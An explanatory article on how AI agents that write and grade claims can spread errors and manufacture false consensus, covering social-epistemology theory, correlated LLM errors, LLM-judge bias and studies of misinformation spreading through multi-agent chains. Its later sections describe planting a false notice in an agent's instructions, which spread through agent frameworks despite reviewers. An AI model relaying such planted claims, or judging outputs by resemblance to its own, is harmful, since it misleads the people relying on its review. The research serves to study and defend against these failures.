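# Epistemic risks of AI agents generating and reviewing claims at scale: error propagation, homogenisation and manufactured consensus

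## When agreement counts as evidence

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text and produce new text. Many now work as agents, which means they are set up to act over several steps, such as searching, writing, reviewing or messaging other agents. Agents write research papers, summaries and posts, and other agents grade, condense and cite them. This could damage what people know in several ways. One mistake may spread through many texts, the texts may grow alike, and readers may take agreement among agents as support for a claim that has little evidence behind it. How far agreement supports a claim is an old question in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people learn from one another, and most of the tools for answering it are older than language models.

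AI agents already generate and review a fair number of claims. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of published US news articles, and they point to systems that act as tutors, peer reviewers and scientists. They leave open whether a model can have justified beliefs, and argue that what matters for safety is how agents affect people and other agents.

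In a hypothetical case, an agent analyses laboratory data and writes a paper whose main claim (a single statement that can be true or false) is that a certain additive makes batteries last 12% longer. Three other agents review the paper and recommend it, each acting as an LLM judge, a language model that grades or accepts the output of a model or a person. Some months later, another agent cites the 12% figure in a survey of battery research. Anyone who looks the matter up now finds five texts that agree. The ground truth, meaning the correct answer as fixed by something other than the opinions being tested, is how long batteries with the additive actually last. Only the first agent had any data on this, and only one set, so if it misread a column, all five texts are wrong.

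In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes someone who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to check the memory by picturing a page of the timetable. But if nothing can test whether the pictured page is correct, it cannot confirm the remembered time. Wittgenstein compares this to a man who doubts a story in the morning newspaper and buys more copies of the same newspaper to make sure. The extra copies could expose a printing fault in the first one, but they cannot show whether the reporter got the story right. Similarly, running one model three times over the battery paper can catch a slip that happens by chance in a single run, but it will miss whatever the model gets wrong every time.

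### Goldman's condition

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) works out when a second source adds evidence. He considers a novice who faces two disagreeing experts and cannot judge the subject. Counting the other experts on each side is not a reliable way to decide between them. In his counterexample, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same opinions, yet a thousand of them give the novice no more reason to believe a claim than the guru alone does.

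The proof uses Bayes' rule, by which evidence supports a claim to the extent that the evidence was likelier to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. Let X and Y be two sources and H the claim. Once X has asserted H, Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is true) > P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is false).

If the two probabilities are equal, they cancel and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. A source that repeats 40% of X's true claims and 40% of its false ones is as uninformative as one that repeats them all.

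Suppose a reader starts with even odds on a yes/no claim, and each source is right 80% of the time. One source asserting the claim multiplies the odds by 4 (0.80/0.20), which raises the reader's confidence from 0.50 to 0.80. A second source's agreement may raise it further, depending on how that source came to agree.

| Second source | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if the claim is false | Odds multiply by | Confidence after both |
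|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.94 |
| Copies half the time | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Always copies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.80 |

The half-copier copies half of its answers and gets 80% of the rest right, so it agrees with a true claim 90% of the time. Because of the copying, it also agrees with a false claim 60% of the time. All three second sources look identical to the reader, because each is right 80% of the time and each has just agreed.

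Goldman describes two ways in which Y's agreement with X can add evidence. Y can reach the conclusion without relying on X, as a second eyewitness or a second laboratory does. Or Y can hear X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. A reviewing agent that reruns the battery analysis from the raw data does something like the first, at least for the misread column. An agent that only reads the paper has to rely on criticism, and its approval counts as evidence to the extent that it would have withheld approval from a false result. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (2024) attributes most of the benefit of independence to this kind of criticism, arguing that a group is less likely to accept a false hypothesis when its members bring a wider range of critical viewpoints.

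The philosopher John Pollock suggested that a reader who knows nothing about how sources are connected should assume by default that they are independent. Goldman disagreed, arguing that people in the same field are very often influenced by a common third expert and that novices can know this.

A reliable source can still add no evidence to what others have said. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a case in which Anna and Beth each answer 90% of logic problems correctly, and Chad tosses a coin to decide which of them to copy. Chad is also right 90% of the time, and nobody can predict his answer for certain when Anna and Beth differ. But his answer is worthless to anyone who has already seen theirs, because it adds only the result of a coin toss. An agent that answers by looking up one of two papers is in Chad's position, and a high score on an accuracy test would not reveal this.

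Barnett also shows that opinions can be dependent even when nobody has copied anyone else. Suppose Dawn tells the sex of a chicken from its head movements, while millions of other people tell it from the bird's strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If Dawn judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, an onlooker should be evenly split, because the millions amount to one opinion. This holds even if they have never met and discovered the method separately. Barnett's test is whether someone who knew how they worked could have predicted their agreement in advance. Similarly, two runs of one language model can make the same mistake without communicating, and different models trained on much the same text may count as anything from one opinion to several.

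### Followers who choose whom to follow

David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), accepts that deciding by counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is true in general. Alexandra (2014), reviewing *What to Believe Now*, explains Coady's alternative, which is that people who cannot judge a claim may still be good at judging who is an expert. If most climate scientists accept human-caused climate change because they trust a few colleagues who did the central work, their choice of whom to trust is evidence, even if none of them checked the result.

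A small calculation shows how much force the reply has. Suppose half of all sources are good (right 90% of the time), the other half are right only 50% of the time, and a reader cannot tell which is which. One source's assertion raises the reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to 70%. Now add a follower who never examines the claim but can partly distinguish good sources from bad ones, and so repeats 90% of what good sources assert and 30% of what bad ones do. Hearing the follower repeat the claim raises the reader's confidence to 80%. More followers, each vetting the source separately, would raise it further, but never past 90%, because vetting the source does not catch the errors that even good sources make.

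This follower satisfies Goldman's condition, because the follower repeats true claims more often than false ones (69% against 40%). Coady's point is therefore better taken as a warning against assuming that followers are blind than as a refutation of the formula. Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013, arguing that someone who defers to a source after assessing it does add support. Barnett answers that the agreement adds nothing to the support the assessment already provides. If Chad vets Beth, finds her reliable and then misses the exam through illness, his good opinion of her supports her answers just as much as if he had taken the exam and copied them.

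For the battery survey, the value of the later agent's citation as evidence depends largely on why the agent picked that paper. The citation is mild evidence if the agent tends to pass over papers with weak methods. If it took whatever a search engine ranked first, and the ranking is unrelated to truth, the citation adds no evidence beyond the paper itself.

Coady extends the argument to rumours. He argues that people tend to drop implausible stories and pass on plausible ones, so a rumour that has travelled far has survived many filters. Alexandra is unconvinced, because a story can seem plausible to a group only because it fits the group's other false beliefs, in which case the filter favours the error. Research on workplace rumours finds that they tend to be accurate and become more so as they circulate. But in a workplace, the hearers have a stake in the truth, several people hold relevant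 facts, and everyone knows who is unreliable. Alexandra advises judging rumours case by case. It seems worth checking whether the same three conditions hold in any population of agents that pass claims to one another.

### Many judges

The most optimistic result about agreement is the French mathematician Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. It assumes that an odd number of judges vote on a yes/no question, that each is right with the same probability, above one half, and that their votes are independent once the true answer is fixed. The majority is then right more often than any single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of judges grows. If nine judges are each right 68% of the time, for example, the majority is right about 87% of the time. This improvement is the appeal of replacing one LLM judge with a panel.

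The most important assumption is that the judges are independent. Nine independent judges who are each right only 60% of the time still produce a correct majority 73% of the time, so weaker judges do less harm than one might expect. But nine copies of the 68% judge all give the same verdict, so their majority is right only 68% of the time. Suppose instead that nine 68% judges share a single verdict on a random half of all questions and judge independently on the rest. Their majority is then right about 78% of the time, and even an unlimited number of such judges would reach only 84%.

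Dependence can also make a group's majority less accurate than its individual members. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* discusses this point in relation to disputes among philosophers. Suppose three judges answer six questions, and all of them are right on three. On each of the other three, a different pair makes the same mistake and outvotes the third judge. Each judge is then right on four questions, but the majority is right on only three. The paper observes that neither side of that dispute had estimated how much damage dependence does, so anyone who appeals to the theorem, or to its failure, needs estimates for the particular group of judges.

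### The argument for concern

The worry about agents that write and grade claims at scale rests on five premises:

1. Agents write many of the claims that people meet, and agents grade many of them.
2. Agents' errors are shared: different models tend to be wrong about the same things.
3. False claims pass from one agent's output into another's.
4. Agents reach agreement that goes beyond their evidence, or somebody makes them appear to.
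5. Readers and institutions treat that agreement as support.

If all five premises hold, people will believe some false claims with more confidence than the evidence warrants, and asking another agent for a second opinion will often fail to expose them. Either shared errors or the passing-on of claims would be enough to break Goldman's condition. The harm also depends on the premise about readers, because a reader who gave five dependent texts the weight of one would not be misled by the other four. All five premises are matters of degree, and the problem would be much smaller if agents' errors overlapped only modestly, or if reviewing agents caught most false claims before anyone cited them.

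Several groups have published versions of the argument. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, a paper with thirty authors, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) name three ways AI could degrade a society's ability to form accurate beliefs: persuasion and manipulation, people handing their thinking over to AI, and feedback loops. They believe these loops, which run between people and AI systems and also among AI systems, already make ideas more alike. They argue that AI poses a risk of this wider degradation, but they don't predict that it will happen. They also think AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", though not by default.

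Marchal and colleagues warn that agents poorly aligned with human standards of knowledge could cause "epistemic drift", and that human review of agents' work could become obsolete. *Epistemic Destabilization* warns that AI output could overload the systems that validate knowledge. It proposes ways to measure the overload but analyses no new data.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, gives the most concrete account of how institutions interpret agreement. It uses the example of a government agency that invites public comments and verifies every sender's identity, so nobody can pose as many people. Officials have long treated a large volume of well-argued letters as a sign of effort and strong feeling. Once AI drafts the letters, their number and quality no longer indicate either, so the agency can misjudge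 public opinion even though every sender is real. The draft also describes an "epistemic flood", in which producing plausible content is far easier than checking it.

Human experts do not fully meet Goldman's condition either. They train in the same schools, read the same journals and answer to the same funders. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Several favourable reports from company-sponsored trials would therefore be weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports. Special concern about AI agents needs evidence that their judgements are more dependent than the human judgements they replace, or that readers are worse at discounting for the dependence.

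## Shared errors across models

The argument for concern depends on agents being wrong about the same things. Correlated errors are mistakes that different models make on the same items more often than chance and shared difficulty would produce. The definition excludes these two factors because they can make two models miss many of the same questions even if the models aren't especially alike.

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30% of items. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 9% of items (0.3 × 0.3). If each were wrong on half the items, both would be wrong on 25% by chance. Differences in difficulty also increase shared errors. Suppose each judge misses 10% of the items in an easy half and 50% in a hard half, with unrelated errors within each half. Each is still wrong on 30% overall, but both are wrong on 13%. If both were wrong on 20%, something besides chance and difficulty,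 such as similar training text, would have to explain the rest.

Researchers usually report the correlation between the two judges' records of errors:

ρ = (P(both wrong) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the judges' error rates. It is 0 when the overlap is what chance would give, and 1 when the judges err on exactly the same items. In the example, difficulty alone gives a correlation of 0.19, and an overlap of 20% gives 0.52. So ρ corrects for accuracy but not for difficulty. Either source of overlap makes a panel's agreement weaker evidence, but using less similar models would only remove the part that comes from their similarity.

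### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is how many fully independent judges would carry as much information as a given panel. To derive it, score each error as 1 and each correct verdict as 0, and suppose that k judges have the same error variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between every pair. The sum of their errors has k variances and k(k − 1) covariances of size ρσ², so the average error has variance

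σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

With n independent judges the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula in the 1960s for surveys that sample people in clusters. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, it gives 9/4.128, or 2.18 votes. Adding judges with the same correlation raises the figure towards a limit of 1/ρ, which is about 2.6.

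The formula uses only correlations between pairs of judges, so it misses patterns that involve three or more. For example, it gives three full votes to three judges who are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. Their majority is right 75% of the time if the number of wrong judges on an item is always one or three, but only 25% of the time if it is always zero or two, with the four possible patterns equally common in each case. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, makes the general point that no statistic based on pairs can determine how often a whole panel fails at once. The effective number of votes is therefore a useful summary of redundancy, but it does not predict a panel's accuracy.

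### Nine judges

Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Most of the tests used natural-language inference. In the main dataset, MNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI uses the same task with different sentences, and AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as the ground truth. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, split evenly between high, medium and low agreement among the people who labelled them.

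On MNLI, the judges were each wrong on 28% to 36% of items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli also simulated a panel in which each judge kept its own pattern of errors at each level of difficulty but voted independently. This panel was right about 94% of the time. Independence helps more here than in a yes/no vote because there are three possible labels, so wrong votes can split. Results were similar on a fourth dataset, RewardBench, in which judges pick the better of two chatbot replies.

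| Dataset | Panel majority right | Best single judge right | Simulated independent panel right | Effective votes of nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those. That is much better than the panel's overall record, so unanimity is informative, but independent judges of this quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong.

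Item difficulty explains only part of the correlation between judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement, which preserves the effect of difficulty but removes other sources of correlation, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06. With human disagreement divided more finely, into ten levels, difficulty explained between 13% and 34% of the shortfall from independence, depending on the dataset. The true share could be larger, because human disagreement is an imperfect guide to which items are hard for models. Rewording the instructions, reversing the label order and making the models' answers more random barely changed the effective number of votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

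Human panels did better, with 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. However, Kohli's calculation draws ten labels at random for each item from the pooled answers of the 100 annotators, rather than following actual panels of people. Ten votes also have a slight advantage over nine, and the formula gives 3.9 to 5.5 for nine people. A bigger concern is that the same annotators' majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most of them share counts as correct, while a mistake that all the models share counts against the models. The human figures are therefore probably too high. They also describe annotators working alone, and provide little evidence about how independent a panel of scientists from the same field would be.

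Kohli then tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. Another method weights each judge by its measured accuracy, which requires some ground truth. Across the four datasets, neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene lowered accuracy to 70.7%, which is unsurprising because it treats agreement as a sign of reliability. A method that gives less weight to judges with correlated errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

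Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the votes and that no weighting can fix it. This seems slightly too strong, because giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 41% on RewardBench and 33% on AlphaNLI. But identifying the best judge requires ground truth, and no weighting can recover the right answer to the 51 MNLI items that no judge answered correctly.

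### More accurate models, more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using data on over 350 models. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard where 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Each question has three wrong options, so picking among them at random would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

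Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are much more plausible than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of the mistakes on a question and the other two attract 15% each, two unrelated models that both answer wrongly will choose the same option about 54% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The 60% figure therefore shows that models often choose the same wrong answers, but not that they do so because they are built alike.

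Pairs of models agreed more on their mistakes if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after accounting for company and architecture. On Helm, the fitted equation implies about 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

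Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They take the rate at which two models choose the same option, subtract the rate expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divide by the largest excess possible:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

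Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, so it does not treat two models that slightly prefer different options as completely different. Among 130 models in five accuracy bands, those in the more accurate bands were more similar to models from other developers.

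Similarity between models also distorts grading. Goel and colleagues had nine LLM judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the graded models. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues show how this can arise when a judge's own answers serve as the key. The judge accepts wrong answers that match its own, so it overrates weaker models. It also underrates stronger models, because it rejects correct answers to questions it got wrong. In the battery case, a reviewing agent that misread the same column as the author would likewise approve the 12% figure.

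Models' errors can become more correlated even as the models make fewer errors in common. Suppose two older judges are each wrong on 30% of items, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both are then wrong on 15.3% of items. If two newer judges are each wrong on 10% of items, with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on only 6.4%. But when the first judge is wrong, the second is right 49% of the time in the older pair and only 36% of the time in the newer pair. So as models improve, there may be fewer errors in total while a second opinion exposes a smaller proportion of those that remain.

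### Accuracy and independence

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate these two effects. They define false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim. Rearranging the definition of ρ gives its rate among false claims:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, both models will accept 8.8% of false claims. Halving the correlation lowers that share to 6.4%, while halving both error rates lowers it to 3.7%.

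The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on true and false claims from five datasets. They compared each model's yes/no answer with the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Two models can reach the same answer through different internal processes, so errors might be more independent across models for probes than for answers.

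With both methods set to accept the same share of claims, probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of the reduction came from the first term of the formula, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors (0.28 against 0.25). The probes were more accurate, as expected, because they had labelled examples and the answers did not. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but changed false agreement by only about one percentage point.

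Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without ground truth. They pair each claim with its opposite and look for models that accept both. If two models each accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they must share an error, whichever claim is false. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth.

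A judge of a different design might still make different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. They compared two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with low-cost LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on benchmarks that people had already graded. For each decision model, they took the 84 wrong grades it was most confident in and checked how the three LLM judges had graded the same work. The LLM judges gave the same wrong grade as Jev in 96.0% of cases and the same wrong grade as the Decider in 86.5%. The expected rates were 50.3% and 47.9%, based on how often each LLM judge gave that wrong grade to other work with the same criterion and human grade.

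The most confident errors are an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors on graded scales, the excess over the expected rate was between 9 and 34 percentage points. Some of this excess may come from the human grades. On most of these scales, Jev and all the LLM judges graded more harshly than people did, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human graders may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. The human graders also disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several human grades. The Decider is also less different than it looks, because Perplexity built it by further training a language model, and its training code uses labels from an OpenAI model.

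The researchers simulated a system that keeps a decision model's confident verdicts and sends the rest to one of the low-cost LLM judges. The system saved money, but it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the confidence cut-off.

### Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys

Some of these shared errors may be cases where the models are right and the ground truth is wrong. Of the 51 items that every judge failed in Kohli's study, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on 22, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "correct" label. But ambiguity does not explain all of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. They had 1.99 on RewardBench, where the right answers do not depend on a vote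 among annotators.

Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem for the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors. Suppose 5% of yes/no questions have the wrong answer in the key, and two judges err independently. If each is truly wrong 30% of the time, the faulty key creates a correlation of about 0.03 between their apparent errors. If each is truly wrong only 10% of the time, the correlation is 0.25, because many of their apparent errors are then questions that both answered correctly. A few bad labels could therefore make accurate models look more alike than they are. Goel and colleagues partly address this. Mislabelled questions should be concentrated among those that most models "miss", but similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions than on the others. Gorbett and colleagues found that their probes' errors were more correlated on a set of carefully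 checked statements (0.36) than on their noisiest dataset (0.19), the opposite of what label noise alone would produce.

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models share errors because they lack the same pieces of knowledge. If this were the cause, a model should get questions that need the same piece right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest such pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mostly from one very small model. After Ali corrected for this preference, only a marginal pattern remained. The result counts against knowledge gaps that some models have and others don't, but it is weak evidence about mistakes common to every model, because a question that all 24 get wrong can't show a difference between them.

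Multiple-choice questions may also give a misleading picture of open-ended work, though not necessarily by exaggerating the problem. Chen tested models on 79 graduate-level science questions with and without the answer options. With the options, every question got a correct answer from at least one model, as usually happens when dozens of models guess from a short list. Without them, all the models failed on the same 10 questions. All 67 models in Chen's pool also failed on the same 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Some of those 17 failures may be automatic grading errors, since the best model scored only 84%, which is low for current models on that benchmark. More importantly, models that all fail an open-ended question may give different wrong answers, and a reader who saw them disagree would have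 some warning.

Models also share errors on yes/no questions and in forecasting. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), all four models tested were wrong on 172 of 3,000 yes/no questions about features of the world's writing systems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three worth 1.2 independent votes. The paper compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Forecasting errors are also almost bound to be correlated, because every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

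Most of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have surpassed. Kohli's panel includes GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and the leaderboards that Kim and Goel used are older than Kohli's study. Chen's pool is more recent and includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, while Rao and Callison-Burch used models available in September and October 2026, mostly from the cheaper tiers. When they substituted each company's more expensive model, it repeated Jev's confident errors almost as often (94.8%). None of these studies includes the strongest models of December 2026. Newer models probably make fewer errors of the kinds these benchmarks measure, but the studies give no reason to expect their remaining errors to be independent.

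## Error propagation from agent to agent

Kohli's nine judges made the same mistakes without seeing one another's answers. When agents read each other's work, errors can also propagate, meaning that a false claim moves from one agent's output into another's and the receiving agent relies on it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this reliance "adoption" in *From Spark to Fire*. An agent adopts a claim if its output implies the claim or if its conclusion would not hold without it.

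An agent that repeats a claim has not necessarily adopted it. In the battery case, an agent might quote the 12% figure in order to dispute it. An agent that advises a manufacturer to buy the additive because of the paper has adopted the figure, even if the advice never mentions a number. This kind of reliance is harder to trace, because a search for "12%" would miss it.

### A model of how a claim spreads

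Xie and colleagues model a false claim somewhat like an infection. Each agent i has a probability sᵢ(t) of holding the claim at round t, and the average across agents is the claim's coverage. The model has two main parameters. The adoption probability β is the chance that reading one adopter's output makes an agent adopt the claim in the next round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an adopter drops the claim in a given round, through self-correction, an outside check or forgetting.

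An agent reads the output of certain other agents. Agent j fails to pass the claim on with probability 1 − βsⱼ(t), and multiplying these terms gives the chance that everyone the agent reads fails. One minus that product is the chance that at least one succeeds. The update equation combines this with recovery:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads.

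Suppose five agents all read one another and one starts with the false claim. For groups like this, which the paper calls decentralised, the fitted values are β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. After one round, the first agent still holds the claim with probability 0.975, and each of the other four has adopted it with probability 0.37. Expected coverage is therefore (0.975 + 4 × 0.37)/5, or about 49%. After another round it is 78%, because the new adopters pass the claim on too.

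The equation treats each exposure as an independent chance to persuade. Two adopters convince a third agent with probability 1 − 0.63², or 60%, even if one copied the other. An agent that followed Goldman's condition would give the copied message no extra weight, and the claim would spread more slowly.

While few agents hold the claim, the separate chances of adopting it roughly add up, and the equation predicts growth whenever

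βρ > δ.

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, meaning the largest absolute eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom. It is roughly the factor by which the number of paths through the network grows with each extra step. When five agents all read one another, ρ is 4, so βρ is 1.48 and the condition holds easily. Meeting the condition is not alarming in itself, because it would also hold if β were only 0.01, and adoption would then grow by just 1.5% per round.

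The condition can also fail to warn of a fast spread. In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the one before it. Paths run out at the end of the chain, so ρ is zero and the condition predicts no growth at any value of β. Yet coverage reached 0.92 in the paper's layered workflows, with fitted values of β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005. The paper's appendix confirms that these workflows were strictly one-way chains of five agents, with no feedback that could raise ρ above zero. (A variant with some backward links reached 0.82.)

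The full update equation works for the chain. The table shows what the equation implies when one agent starts with the claim. In the chain, this is the first agent.

| Round | Coverage, five fully connected agents | Coverage, one-way chain of five |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 49% | 38% |
| 2 | 78% | 57% |
| 3 | 92% | 75% |
| 4 | 96% | 93% |

The growth condition fails for a chain because it describes long-run behaviour. The first agent in a chain has no upstream agent to reinfect it, so the claim eventually dies out. But with a recovery rate of 0.005, the first agent takes about 140 rounds to reach a 50% chance of dropping the claim, and most workflows finish long before that. The probability that the claim survives each handoff is a more useful measure for a chain. Xie and colleagues describe the growth condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

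### Copying and relying

In the experiment behind the fitted values, the researchers gave one agent a random, meaningless codeword and counted another agent as infected when its output contained exactly the same string. The value of 0.37 is therefore a rate of copying, not of adoption as the paper defines it. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each type of network and fitted two parameters to four points on each average curve, so a close fit is not strong evidence for the equation. The fit also started all five agents at the same average level, so the percentages in the table come from the equation, not from observation.

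Another experiment in the paper comes closer to measuring reliance. The researchers tested groups of three or four agents in six popular software frameworks for running agents. In the first agent's instructions, they planted a plausible but outdated notice that data had moved to a new source. In five frameworks every agent ended up infected, and in the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. Some groups included a reviewer or quality checker, which did not reliably stop the notice.

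How far the notice spread depended heavily on which agent received it first. In groups where a supervisor passes work to and from the others, planting the notice with the supervisor infected every agent. Planting it with an ordinary worker produced an infection rate of only 10% in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. A supervisor can therefore limit the spread of a worker's error, but this arrangement has no check on the supervisor's own errors.

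The paper also argues that errors become harder to correct with time. A correction in round 2 came after an average of 1.0 polluted rounds, compared with 3.9 for one in round 6. However, this measure counts the rounds before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if late corrections worked perfectly.

### Chains that remove errors

Passing work along a chain can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. In these runs they studied hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models produce by themselves, rather than planted errors. Each agent received the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version.

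The researchers split each answer into single claims and gave the answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1. The score combines how closely the claims match a list of reference facts with an LLM judge's rating of them, so it is not the share of claims that are false. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, which the study measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

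Jamshidi and colleagues also tracked what happened to claims at each handoff. Agents corrected 35% of them and made another 19% less wrong, while 21% of the errors survived unchanged and 7% got worse. Agents spoiled or needlessly removed 4% that had been true. They deleted 11% of the claims, so part of the improvement came from writing less.

The order of the models complicates the headline result. The third agent's average score matches LLaMA-3-70B's overall average to six decimal places, and the other averages fit the same pattern. Evidently GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. A drop in the score could therefore mean only that LLaMA scores better than GPT-5.3.

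The study also tried all six orders of the three models. GPT-5.3's score averaged 0.418 when it wrote first, and 0.326 and 0.338 in the two orders where it wrote last. Reading earlier answers therefore seems to help this model by about 0.09, a little over half of the original drop of 0.15. But its accuracy was almost the same in both positions (0.792 when first, 0.789 and 0.791 when last). This suggests the small loss of accuracy in the main runs came mostly from ending with LLaMA. It also leaves some doubt about whether the lower score reflects fewer errors or just safer wording.

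### Planted and natural errors

One study found that a false claim reached almost every agent, and the other found that errors tend to fade. Both results can be right because the studies involved very different kinds of error.

No agent could have learned from its training where a particular company keeps its data, so none had grounds to object to the notice about the data source. The notice was also in the first agent's instructions, which developers train models to follow, so it was reasonable for that agent to rely on it. The near-total spread is therefore weak evidence of how readily agents believe each other's mistakes.

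A slip about photosynthesis is easier to catch, because the next model was trained on thousands of correct descriptions. In the spreading model, such an error has a low β and a high δ. A natural error can still spread far if later models have learned the same misconception, because they will not correct it and may add detail that makes it more convincing. The correlated errors in Kohli's study would therefore also weaken error correction along a chain.

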